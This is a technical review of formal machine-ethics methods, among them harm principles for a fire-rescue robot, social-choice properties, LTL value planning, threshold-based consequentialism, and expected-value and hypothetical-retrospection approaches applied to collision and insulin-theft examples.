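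| Harm avoidance | for every harmful φ: π ⊬ φ, or π′ ⊢ φ for every π′ in Π | it ends with no harm that another plan avoids |

"Hedonism" here means only that a plan has to bring some overall benefit, not the usual view that only pleasure is good. Since every harmful sentence is either true or false at the start, harm avoidance permits exactly the plans that satisfy both other harm principles.

### What the robot may do

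If goodness is the number of uninjured employees, utilitarianism permits the five plans that begin with `evac`. Limarga and colleagues then add a score for the building. With their weights, the injuries caused by delaying evacuation are exactly as bad as the damage caused by delaying extinguishing, so utilitarianism permits both `[evac, extg]` and `[extg, evac]`, each with or without a call at the end. If they rank safety above property, only `[evac, extg]` and `[evac, extg, call]` are permitted.

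Hedonism permits nothing in any of these versions. Nobody is injured yet when the robot starts, so even a perfect rescue only keeps things from getting worse.

The harm principles avoid the need for an exchange rate between injuries and buildings. They give these verdicts:

| Principle | Only safety counts | Only property counts | Both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new harm | evacuate first | every plan | evacuate first |
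| Remove harm | every plan | extinguish first | extinguish first |
| Harm avoidance | evacuate first | extinguish first | none |

If only safety counts, "remove harm" permits the robot to leave everyone inside, because there are no injuries yet to remove. If only property counts, "no new harm" permits it to ignore the fire, because the fire is already burning. When safety and property both count, these two principles require different first actions, and "harm avoidance" permits nothing.

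That dilemma seems to come from how the harm is encoded rather than from the fire. The plan `[evac, extg]` ends with the fire out, yet the remove harm principle forbids it. The published verdicts fit only a harm that exists at the start, disappears if the robot extinguishes the fire first, and persists if the robot evacuates first. If the harmful sentence were "the building is on fire", remove harm would permit any plan that includes `extg`. Harm avoidance would then permit the three plans that evacuate first and put the fire out later, which is what most people would want.

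Limarga and colleagues present the "no new harm" principle as the idea that an agent should not actively cause harm, but their formula does not mention causes. If the robot only calls the fire department, the fire injures the employees. Evacuating them would have prevented the injuries, so the principle forbids only making the call. Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm rule for plans permits it, because the same injuries would occur if the robot did not call. Their rule always permits doing nothing.

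### Fifteen properties

To compare the principles, Limarga and colleagues define eight properties based on the ethics literature and adapt seven from social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions. The seven come from Lindström's *A Semantic Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, where the function selects the most plausible states of the world instead of the permissible plans. In the table, U is utilitarianism, H hedonism, N no new harm, R remove harm and A harm avoidance.

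| Property | What it requires | U | H | N | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential equivalence | plans with the same end state get the same verdict | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Maximal welfare | no plan is better than a permissible one | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Aggregationism | any plan at least as good as a permissible one is permissible | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Independence | a plan permissible in one list is permissible in every list that contains it | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
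| Beneficence | every permissible plan improves on the start | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Positive responsibility | plans that make the same new facts true get the same verdict | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Negative responsibility | plans that keep the same old facts true get the same verdict | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Harmlessness | if a plan is permissible, so is any plan with the same harms or only some of them | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
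| Consistency preservation | if there are any plans, at least one is permissible | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Iteration | applying the principle again to the permissible plans changes nothing | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cut | removing impermissible plans makes no permissible plan impermissible | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Aizerman | removing impermissible plans makes no other impermissible plan permissible | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
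| Chernoff | a permissible plan stays permissible if any other plans are removed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Sen | if some plan is permissible in two lists, every plan permissible in their overlap is permissible in both | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Arrow | if a permissible plan remains in a shortened list, no verdict on the remaining plans changes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The theorem that states these results is true but incomplete for hedonism. It lists only four properties: consequential equivalence, aggregationism, independence and beneficence. The table correctly adds six from social choice theory. All six hold because hedonism compares each plan only with the starting state, so adding or removing other plans never changes the verdict on a given plan.

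Five of the seven social choice rows follow from one result, that Arrow's property holds for all five principles. Lindström proves that Arrow's property is equivalent to Chernoff's and Sen's together, that Chernoff's implies cut, and that cut implies iteration. Of the seven properties, only consistency preservation and Aizerman's property distinguish the principles from one another.

Consistency preservation is the most important property for an agent that has to act. Utilitarianism satisfies it because any finite list of scored plans has a best one, however bad that plan is. Hedonism sets a standard that all the plans might fail to meet. The harm principles permit a plan only if every other plan also involves all of its relevant harms, and there may be no such plan. The Asimovian principle that Lindner and colleagues formalised is essentially harm avoidance, and it permits no plan in either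 the switch or the footbridge case.

Whether an empty result is a fault depends on what the principle is for. Limarga and colleagues find consistency preservation less compelling in ethics than in voting, since every plan may be wrong in a real dilemma. But if the robot then does nothing by default, the employees are injured and the building burns.

The failures of Aizerman's property are stranger. When both safety and property count, harm avoidance permits no plan. But if the robot has no fire extinguisher, every remaining plan leaves the building damaged, so this damage no longer counts against any of them, and `[evac]` and `[evac, call]` become permissible. The robot may therefore rescue people only if it has no extinguisher.

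This can happen only in a dilemma. If the full list contains a permissible plan, that plan remains when impermissible ones are removed, and by Arrow's property the verdicts on all remaining plans stay the same. Lindström shows more generally that consistency preservation and Arrow's property together imply Aizerman's.

The tick showing that the principle of no new harm satisfies positive responsibility is correct if each harmful sentence states a single fact, but the definition also allows compound sentences, which can make it wrong. Suppose the robot can flood a room with gas that smothers the fire, and the harmful sentence is "the room is full of gas and someone is in it". Flooding the room with people inside and flooding it after they have left can make the same new fact true, that there is gas in the room. The principle permits only the second plan, so it violates positive responsibility.

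### Choosing the harms in the collision example

Limarga and colleagues' definition of no new harm applies directly to the car that cannot stop, though they do not discuss car crashes. Nobody is dead at the start, and the three listed plans are to go straight on, left or right. Whether a plan satisfies the definition depends entirely on which sentences count as harmful.

| Harmful sentences | Straight on | Left | Right |
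|---|---|---|---|
| "A dies", "B dies", "C dies", "D dies" | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| "someone dies" | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| "at least k people die", for k = 1, 2, 3, … | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

If each person's death is encoded as a separate sentence, every option causes a death that another option avoids. "No new harm" therefore forbids all three options, because it does not count violations. Ethan counts violations, so it gave the right answer when each person had a separate concern. If the deaths are encoded as the single sentence "someone dies", the harm is unavoidable, so it no longer distinguishes between the options.

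The third set of sentences always gives the intended result. If the only harmful sentences are "at least k people die" for every k from 1 upwards, the "no new harm" principle permits exactly the options with the fewest deaths.

To prove this, let n(π) be the number of people who die under option π, and let m be the smallest value of n(π) among the listed options. "At least k people die" is true after π exactly when n(π) ≥ k.

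- Suppose n(π) = m. The harms of π are the sentences for k = 1 to m. Every other option also kills at least m people, so all of these sentences are true whatever the car does. None of them is avoidable, and π is permissible.
- Suppose n(π) > m. Then "at least m + 1 people die" is true after π. It was false at the start, and it is false after an option that kills only m people. It is therefore a new and avoidable harm, and π is impermissible.

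For the car, m is 1. Going straight on makes "at least two people die" true, which either turn avoids.

The proof works because these harms are nested, meaning that an option with more deaths has all the harms of an option with fewer, and at least one more. With this choice of harms, the "no new harm" principle gives the same verdicts as a utilitarianism that counts only deaths, so it also satisfies maximal welfare and consistency preservation. A cross in the table therefore means that the principle does not guarantee the property, though some encodings may still have it.

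Adding damage to the car as a further harm produces the wrong result, much as it did for Ethan. Steering to the right would then cause an avoidable harm, so the car has to kill C. Counting deaths and injuries separately also fails. If one option kills one person and the other injures eleven, each causes a harm that the other avoids, so neither is permissible.

To rank deaths above injuries, a designer would need harms such as "more than i people die, or exactly i die and at least j are injured", for every i ≥ 0 and j ≥ 1. These harms are nested again, but the principle now gives the right answer only because the designer has built a ranking of outcomes into them, which the principle was supposed to avoid.

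Writing such sentences requires interpretation as well as logic. *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a prototype in which a person and a language model together turn principles such as beneficence into rules for a planner. The prototype involves a person because interpreting these principles depends on context and is often controversial.

### Values over the whole course of events

Under all five principles, the verdict on a plan depends on its end state. Suppose one robot locks the employees in a corridor for a minute to clear its way to the fire, then lets them out unharmed, while another never locks the door. If both plans lead to the same end state, consequential equivalence requires the same verdict on both.

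*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by writing values in linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe a whole sequence of states. `G φ` means that φ holds at every moment, and `F φ` means that it holds at some moment. The first robot would violate the value `G ¬locked_in` even though everyone got out. One of the paper's own examples is a rule to close external doors immediately after opening them in cold weather.

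The printed definition of `G` lacks a negation sign. As written, `G φ` means that φ never holds, so `G ¬dangerous` would require the robot to be dangerous at every moment. The worked example uses the intended meaning, that φ always holds.

The values are ranked in several levels. Grandi and colleagues give two ways to compare plans within a level. Under the qualitative order, one plan is better than another only if it satisfies every value the other satisfies and at least one more. Under the quantitative order, it is better if it satisfies more values.

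Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays it, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Never being dangerous is its top value, and never being annoying comes second. The robot also has two desires, to reach its destination and to get there without delay. A setting called the degree of morality determines where the desires fall among the values:

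| Position of the desires | Away from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Third, below both values | ask | ask |
| Second, above not annoying people | horn | ask |
| First, above both values | horn | horn |

Grandi and colleagues would use the second setting for urgent deliveries and rule out the first position, so that the robot's goals never override safety. This is useful because it lets urgency affect a robot's behaviour within fixed limits.

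However, the example does not need temporal logic. Once the horn makes `annoyed` and `dangerous` true, they stay true, so checking the end state would give the same verdicts on both values. A modeller can often turn a requirement about the past into a fact about the end state this way, but has to remember to add a record for each requirement.

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, a later paper by Grandi, Lorini and Parker, shows the difference better. A childcare robot shares toys between Adam and Beth. Its values are that each child ends up with at least one toy, that nobody ever takes a toy from someone else, and that the children end up with equally many. The ban on taking toys applies to actions and the other two values apply to outcomes, so a single language covers both duties and consequences. If there is only one toy, the robot gives it to one of the children, but if equality ranks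 first, it keeps the toy so that neither child has one.

*Formal Raising* also extends ethical requirements from single states to a system's behaviour over time. It cites a logic by Priya and Rao that combines obligation, permission and prohibition with time. They use it to specify and verify properties such as fairness.

In the collision example, no option satisfies the value "nobody ever dies" for all four people. Grandi and colleagues call this a moral conflict, and their two orders resolve it differently:

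| Values, all at one level | Qualitative order | Quantitative order |
|---|---|---|
| "A never dies", and so on for each person | all three | left, right |
| "nobody dies" | all three | all three |
| "fewer than k people die", for k = 1 to 4 | left, right | left, right |

The table lists the options that no other option beats. When each person is treated as a separate value, going straight on saves C and D, and steering left saves A, B and D. Neither group contains the other, so the qualitative order cannot compare the two options. On the same facts, the "no new harm" principle forbids all three options because it requires a plan to do at least as well as every alternative on every harm. The qualitative order permits all three because it only requires that no alternative is clearly better.

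Comparing two given plans is quick (polynomial time), but finding out whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as is finding out whether the values conflict. A robot may therefore have to settle for a plan that might not be the best. It can still explain why it preferred one plan to another, because a single level of the ranking always determines the preference. For example, away from the theatre, it would report that the horn annoys people.

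Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that a value in their system is either satisfied or not, which suits a ban on killing better than a wish to reduce pollution. They had not yet tried the system on a robot.

### Consequences that are good enough

Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, use thresholds instead of rankings. Each agent gives each value, such as privacy, a weight for its importance, and gives each proposition a weight for how well it does on that value. A proposition is acceptable if it reaches the agent's threshold on every value. The theory is therefore a form of satisficing consequentialism, which requires consequences only to be good enough, not the best possible.

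In their example, the agent's threshold is 1 for value Q and 2 for value P:

| Proposition | Weight on Q | Weight on P | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 2 | 1 | no |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| p3 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| p4 | 1 | 3 | yes |

The actions are written in STRIPS, a planning language that lists the facts each action requires, makes true and makes false. The agent may use an action only if every proposition it makes true is acceptable. At the start, p1 and p2 are true, and the goal is p4. Because p1 is unacceptable, the agent may not use an action that adds both p4 and p1, even though p1 is already true. It may still reach p4 through actions that leave p1 unchanged, because the rule covers only what an action adds.

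This means that the rescue robot need not put out a fire it did not start. Wyner and colleagues offer a stricter rule, under which an action must remove any unacceptable proposition that it requires. Even this rule would not make the robot put out the fire, because evacuating people does not require the building to be on fire.

The agent can also mark a proposition's weight on a value as indeterminate, in which case the proposition automatically passes on that value. For example, if nobody has assessed the injuries an action would cause, the robot may cause them.

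Wyner and colleagues contrast their approach with systems that label each action as promoting or demoting a value. Such a system can represent that one beer promotes happiness, but has no simple way to represent that eight beers are too many. A threshold can represent that a value has reached a sufficient level.

Thresholds are less suited to minimising deaths. In the collision example, if each person's death is a separate proposition below the threshold for the value of life, the car is not permitted to take any of its options, and lowering the threshold permits all of them. To get the intended answer, the designer has to add propositions such as "two people die" and set the threshold between one death and two. This has the same weakness as the hard constraint "no more than one death".

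Although Wyner and colleagues call their theory consequentialist, it violates the property that Limarga and colleagues treat as the hallmark of consequentialism. The theory forbids actions based on their individual consequences rather than those of the whole plan, so an action that makes p1 true is forbidden even if a later action makes p1 false again and the plan ends in the same state as an acceptable one.

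### What the properties can settle

Testing a formula against a property can show that the formula does not capture the principle its author had in mind. For example, a version of utilitarianism fails maximal welfare if it permits a plan when a better one is available. Limarga and colleagues go further and call a principle well defined if and only if it satisfies all its distinguishing properties. But they acknowledge that they have no proof that any set of properties singles out one principle.

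A principle that forbids every plan satisfies fourteen of the fifteen properties, four more than utilitarianism. Most of the properties have the form "if a plan is permissible, then …", so they are trivially true when no plan is permissible. The principle also satisfies consequential equivalence, maximal welfare and aggregationism, the three properties that Limarga and colleagues treat as distinguishing utilitarianism.

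Consistency preservation requires at least one plan to be permissible, which excludes a principle that permits none. Together with maximal welfare and aggregationism, it singles out utilitarianism for a given goodness function and finite lists of plans. Maximal welfare ensures that every permissible plan is among the best, and aggregationism makes any equally good plan permissible too. The permissible plans are therefore exactly the best ones.

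These properties still leave the goodness function open. Limarga and colleagues argue that consequential equivalence implies impartiality, because it makes verdicts depend on outcomes and not on who is affected. But the state in which C is dead is different from the state in which D is dead, so the property does not require a principle to treat them alike. A car that counted only its passenger's death would satisfy all ten properties that utilitarianism satisfies, and it could kill A and B. Aggregationism does not require adding up welfare either, since a goodness function that considered only the worst-off person would satisfy it.

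A principle can fail a formal property and still be reasonable. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, discuss an example by Amartya Sen in which a polite guest does not take the largest piece of cake. If the pieces are large, medium and small, the guest may take the medium one. If the large piece is gone, the medium one is now the largest and the guest may not take it. This rule violates Chernoff's property, but it is not irrational.

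They also describe a version of satisficing utilitarianism that permits any option with at least 80% of the welfare of every alternative. With options worth 10, 8 and 7, it permits the first two. If the option worth 10 is removed, the option worth 7 becomes permissible, because 7 is more than 80% of 8. The principle therefore violates Arrow's property, which all five principles above satisfy. Whether that is a flaw is a moral question, namely whether an option's permissibility should depend on better options that are no longer available.

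Dietrich and List divide a moral theory into two parts, which are the features of the options that matter and how those features weigh against each other. Two theories can agree that only violations of rights matter and still differ about the weighing. One permits the options with the fewest violations, so it always permits something, while the other permits only options with no violations and so sometimes permits nothing. The principles "minimise deaths" and "nobody may die" differ in the same way.

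Different theories can also agree on every verdict. Dietrich and List argue that anyone who cares about moral reasons should still distinguish them, much as a scientist might distinguish two theories that make the same predictions. Utilitarianism and the principle "no new harm with nested harms" both forbid the car to go straight on, the first because another option has a better total, and the second because going straight on causes a harm that the car could have avoided. None of the fifteen properties can capture this difference, because each depends only on which plans a principle permits.

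## Choosing when deaths are only probable

So far, each of the car's or the robot's options has had one known result. In practice, an agent would know at best how likely each result is. Suppose that in the collision example the brakes might still work. If the car goes straight on, it kills both A and B with probability 0.4 and otherwise stops in time. If it steers left, it certainly kills C. It cannot steer right.

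"Minimise deaths" does not say which of these quantities to minimise:

| Quantity | Straight on | Left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 1 | straight on |
| Deaths in the worst case | 2 | 1 | left |
| Probability that anyone dies | 0.4 | 1 | straight on |

The expected number of deaths is the average over many such crashes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an expected value of this kind is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that the actual number of deaths cannot guide a decision, because nobody knows it in advance.

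A car following an expected-value rule goes straight as long as the probability of hitting A and B is below 0.5. A worst-case rule, like the least-bad-consequence rule for the doctor's treatments, ignores the probability, so the car would kill C to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing A and B. This makes the worst-case rule a poor general policy for a car, since almost any manoeuvre could in principle kill someone. The rule is easier to defend when nobody can estimate the probabilities.

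### Expected value as a logic program

DT-ProbLog is a logic programming language with probabilities and utilities. The computer scientist van Otterlo (2018), in *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, proposed using it to write down professional codes of ethics, with learning from data to fill in the details. The new version of the collision example could look like this:

```
?::straight; ?::left.
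0.4::hit :- straight.
dies(a) :- hit.
dies(b) :- hit.
dies(c) :- left.
utility(dies(a), -1).
utility(dies(b), -1).
utility(dies(c), -1).
```

The sign `?::` marks a choice, and `0.4::` gives the probability that a rule takes effect. For each choice, the solver works out every combination of chance outcomes, adds up the utilities in each, and averages the totals, weighted by probability. Driving straight ahead scores −0.8 and steering left scores −1, so the program chooses to drive straight ahead.

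A designer who was more worried about double deaths could add an extra penalty for them. Any penalty above 0.5 would make this car steer left. But no finite penalty would reproduce the worst-case rule, because it would have too little effect on the decision whenever the probability of a double death was small enough.

In Van Otterlo's own example, a car can either hit a wall, killing its passenger and scoring −30, or drive over everything in front of it. Each pedestrian scores −10, a baby −20 and a rubbish bin 0. With three pedestrians, a baby and a bin in the road, driving on scores −50, so the car hits the wall. Under these utilities, one passenger is worth three pedestrians. With the same utilities, the car in the original collision example would kill C. If it could not steer left, it would kill A and B to save D.

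### Cake or death

Probabilities can also describe doubts about ethics. In "cake or death", a puzzle that van Otterlo takes from Armstrong in a version by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake or to kill three people. These are the main rules:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `?::ask; ?::bake_cake; ?::kill.` | The agent chooses one of three actions. |
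| `0.5::cake_is_ethical; 0.5::death_is_ethical.` | Exactly one of the two acts is ethical, and each is equally likely to be the one. |
| `killed_ethically :- death_is_ethical, kill.` | If killing is ethical and the agent kills, it has killed ethically. |
| `utility(killed_ethically, 3).` | Killing ethically earns 3 points. |

Similar rules award 1 point for baking if baking is ethical. If an agent asks a companion, other rules allow it to act on the answer. Van Otterlo also gives a version with seven potential victims, in which each ethical killing earns 1 point.

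| Action | Three people | Seven people |
|---|---|---|
| Bake | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Kill | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4 |

If the agent cannot ask, it kills, and it does not need to think that killing is probably right to do so. If p is the probability that killing is ethical and n is the number of people it would kill, killing scores np and baking scores 1 − p, so the agent kills whenever p is greater than 1/(n + 1). The more people it would kill, the less confident it needs to be that killing is ethical. With three people it must be more than 25% confident, and with 99 people more than 1%.

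The agent chooses killing because the program has a line rewarding ethical killing but none penalising unethical killing, so the agent loses no points for being wrong. If the program deducted 3 points for killing people unethically, killing would score 0 and the agent would choose baking instead.

Asking is a weak safeguard because its expected score is only 0.5 higher than that of killing, however many people are at risk. That 0.5 comes entirely from the cakes the agent bakes when killing turns out to be wrong, since the people it spares add nothing to the score. If the penalty for asking is more than 0.5, the agent kills without asking. Van Otterlo gets the same result with a penalty of 20. An agent that does ask still kills everyone half the time.

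The label `killed_ethically` also turns a permission into a goal. Most people who think killing is sometimes permissible, such as in self-defence, don't count those killings as benefits. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) makes the related point that shaping behaviour with numerical rewards for outcomes fits most naturally with consequentialism. A designer who wants to encode a duty not to kill would do better to penalise the deaths, as the program for the car does.

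In another of van Otterlo's examples, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its operator values the object or the robot more. The short route scores 5.625, the long route 5.6, and asking the operator 7.675. However, the robot that asks also adapts its route to whether there is a fire, while the other two options fix the route in advance. A robot that took the long route only when it saw a fire would score 7.6 without asking. Asking therefore adds only 0.075, and the rest of the improvement comes from seeing whether there is a fire.

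### Averaging over moral theories

Cake or death is a small case of moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory to apply. A common proposal gives each theory t a credence c(t), meaning a degree of belief or a share of public support, with the credences adding up to 1. Each theory scores each action a, and the agent picks the action with the highest

c(t₁)·t₁(a) + c(t₂)·t₂(a) + …

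Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) argues that the credences should depend on the situation. In its example, a small robot in a burning hospital can save either one patient in the right-hand room or a stock of insulin in the left-hand room. The country is under blockade, so the insulin might save many lives. Utilitarianism starts with a credence of 0.6 and deontology with 0.4. The robot has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so the utilitarian assessment of the left-hand room is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence for that room by 0.1 and rescale the two credences to sum to 1, which gives about 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology. The credences for the right-hand room stay the same.

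They also describe a more cautious adjustment, which caps the credence in utilitarianism at 0.1 before rescaling. This gives credences of 0.2 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for deontology. The left-hand room scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, and the right-hand room scores 0 and 3. The weighted totals are 0.2 for the left-hand room and 2.4 for the right-hand room, so the robot saves the patient. The original credences would have given 0.6 and 1.2, so the adjustment does not change the decision in this example.

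Szabo and Modgil prove that, under a broad class of methods, an agent that uses different credences for different actions can choose an action that every theory ranks below another. In their example, one theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and a second theory scores them 4 and 3. With credences in the two theories of 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the weighted totals are 2.2 for left and 2.61 for right, so the robot goes right although both theories score the left room higher.

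Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall. They conclude that the result is not necessarily undesirable. But the result depends on where a theory sets its zero, which shouldn't affect a robot's choice of room. If the second theory scored the rooms 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, the left-hand room would still score one point higher, but the totals would be 1 and 0 and the robot would go left.

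Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose combining both kinds of uncertainty in one calculation. They multiply the probability of each contextual fact by the probability that a moral rule takes priority given that fact, then maximise expected utility. Their formula requires the probabilities of the facts to add up to 1, as if only one could be true at a time. But two of the facts in their medical example, that a patient is in critical condition and that the patient has a history of heart disease, can easily both be true.

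### Objections to expected value

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that expected value puts every outcome on a single scale. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. The holiday is worth more, but nobody can say how many apples it is worth, and 1,001 apples are hardly more tempting than 1,000. A programmer who has to decide how many injuries equal a death faces the same difficulty. It does not arise in the collision example, where the only harms are deaths and each counts equally.

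Others object that no crash kills 0.8 people, and that a rule about averages gives little guidance for a single crash. The usual reply is that a manufacturer chooses a policy for many cars. In a thousand crashes like this one, going straight on would kill about 800 people and steering left would kill 1,000.

Drawing on a survey by Brundage, Kolker and colleagues also report the objections that consequentialist theories neglect individual rights and personal commitments and demand too much of people. These objections apply equally when outcomes are certain. A designer can answer the objection about rights by adding a hard constraint, but constraints are difficult to combine with probabilities. For example, a rule against any action that might kill someone would forbid driving. The designer could instead forbid only actions whose risk exceeds some limit, but someone has to set that limit. If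 the limit rises with the benefits of the action, the designer is weighing harms against benefits again.

Expected value holds up fairly well against these objections if the preference counts only deaths and the probabilities are reasonable. It is harder to defend when the preference covers different kinds of harm.

### Letting each outcome argue

Hansson's alternative is hypothetical retrospection. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was justified given what was known at the time. Kolker and colleagues turned this into an algorithm:

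1. For each possible outcome of each action, create an argument that the action was acceptable.
2. Compare every pair of outcomes that belong to different actions. One attacks the other if it did better according to a moral theory and its action was also expected to do better.
3. Start each action at 1 and subtract the probabilities of its attacked outcomes. Choose the action with the highest result, which is its acceptability.

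In the apple example, winning the holiday attacks taking the apple, because a holiday is better than an apple and tossing the coin offered the better prospect. Losing the toss leaves the agent with nothing, which is worse than an apple, but the apple's attack on this outcome fails the second test because the coin still offered the better prospect. Tossing the coin has an acceptability of 1 and taking the apple has an acceptability of 0, so the agent tosses the coin.

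The car that might stop in time has three outcomes to compare. The results depend on what counts as doing better:

| Considerations | Acceptability of straight on | Acceptability of left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | 1 | 0 | straight on |
| Rule: nobody may die | 1 | 0 | straight on |
| Rule: no two people may die | 0.6 | 1 | left |
| Fewer deaths, and no two people may die | 0.6 | 0 | straight on |

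In the first row, C's death is less harmful than the deaths of A and B but cannot attack that outcome, because going straight on had the lower expected number of deaths. Stopping in time does attack C's death.

That row agrees with the expected-value rule because, with a single scale of utility and no ties, hypothetical retrospection always selects the action that maximises expected utility. Nothing can attack that action, because no alternative was expected to do better. Every other action must have at least one outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best action, or its average could not be lower, and the best action's outcome then attacks it. Hypothetical retrospection can still offer a better explanation than the expected-value rule, and it can combine theories that have no common scale.

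Kolker and colleagues' main example fits this result. An automated library could recommend a book to a student the night before a test, but its only evidence that the book is useful is other students' borrowing records. The student passes with probability 0.54 if the library recommends the book and 0.3 if it does not. There is a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

| What counts | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Choice |
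|---|---|---|---|
| Passing (1) | 0.54 | 0.3 | recommend |
| Passing (1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.3 | recommend |
| Passing (1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.3 | ignore |

In a fourth setting, others finding out is immeasurably worse than failing, and the library again ignores the book. The last setting combines the value of passing with a rule against misusing data. Recommending always breaks the rule, so its acceptability is 0. Ignoring the book has an acceptability of 0.3, because the outcome in which the student fails comes under attack. The library ignores the book, though neither action is fully acceptable. (In the printed algorithm, opposing attacks between the same two outcomes cancel out, which would raise the 0.3 to 1 without changing the choice.)

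The "immeasurably worse" setting ranks utilities in classes, and a higher class takes priority however small the probability. This causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose deaths rank above injuries, and a car can either injure fifty people for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. The algorithm chooses to injure the fifty. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of a lifetime supply of apples and a remote chance of a holiday, and concede that expected utility "clearly has a part to play".

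### From single choices to plans

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to sequences of actions. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model that specifies a set of states, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In this case, the number of steps is also fixed. A solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in each state at each step.

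The usual version adds up a single reward. The multi-moral version contains several moral theories, each with its own measure, such as a number for utility or a true-or-false value for whether the agent broke a law. Each theory also has a rank, and lower numbers take priority. Theories can share a rank if the stakeholders have no preference between them or cannot decide.

The algorithm first uses a planner to search for policies for which no alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on one. The possible courses of events under these policies then attack one another as before, except that a theory's attack fails if the policy under attack is better according to a higher-ranked theory. The algorithm selects the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, which is roughly the probability of an outcome that another policy's outcome attacks. In the collision example, ranking "no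 two people may die" above "fewer deaths" would make the car steer left.

Kolker and colleagues' test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the small version, Hal dies with probability 0.84 if he waits two hours for a delivery. If he steals the insulin, he and Carla each die with probability 0.25. Kolker and colleagues rank utilitarianism and an absolute rule against stealing equally. Every outcome of stealing breaks the rule, so its non-acceptability is 1. Waiting scores 0.84, because only the outcome in which Hal dies comes under attack, so Hal should wait. The equal ranking therefore favours the option with more expected deaths, 0.84 compared with 0.5 for stealing.

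These scores come from the paper's diagram. The printed formula also multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of attacks on it. Three outcomes of waiting attack each outcome of stealing, so stealing would score 3 under that formula. A modeller could then raise the score just by splitting one outcome of waiting into two.

The experiments use a larger version with ten-minute steps and a delivery after 200 minutes. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step and Carla has a 0.1 chance. Someone may catch Hal on the way, and he can leave money for Carla.

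| Ranking | Policy selected | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | steal | 0 |
| Both equal, with a rule against stealing at the same rank | steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare equal with a rule against stealing without compensation, Carla's welfare second | steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

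Unlike in the small version, Hal steals here even when the rule has equal rank. Adding the rule raises the score by only 0.128, presumably because Hal often dies or gets caught before he can break it by stealing.

Kolker and colleagues say that compensation lowered the score from 0.237 to 0.147. But the last configuration also moves Carla's welfare to second place, and the same move reduced the score by 0.109 when there was no rule about stealing. Compensation may therefore have had no effect on the score.

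Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a problem with 286 combinations of state and time. The paper predicts that the time will grow exponentially, because the number of possible courses of events does, and recommends the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. A further version adds costs and a budget, so that an investment system, for example, cannot bankrupt its owner by giving to charity.

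### Checking the probabilities

A reader of a probabilistic encoding has to know which chances are linked. In the DT-ProbLog program for the car, one event, `hit`, kills both A and B. Someone might instead write:

```
0.4::dies(a) :- straight.
0.4::dies(b) :- straight.
```

This looks equivalent but makes the two deaths independent. The expected number of deaths is still 0.8, but the probability that both die falls from 0.4 to 0.16, and the probability that anyone dies rises from 0.4 to 0.64. A program that maximises expected value makes the same choice either way, so testing its choices would not reveal the difference. A rule that limits the chance of anyone dying to 0.5 would permit going straight on in the first program and forbid it in the second.

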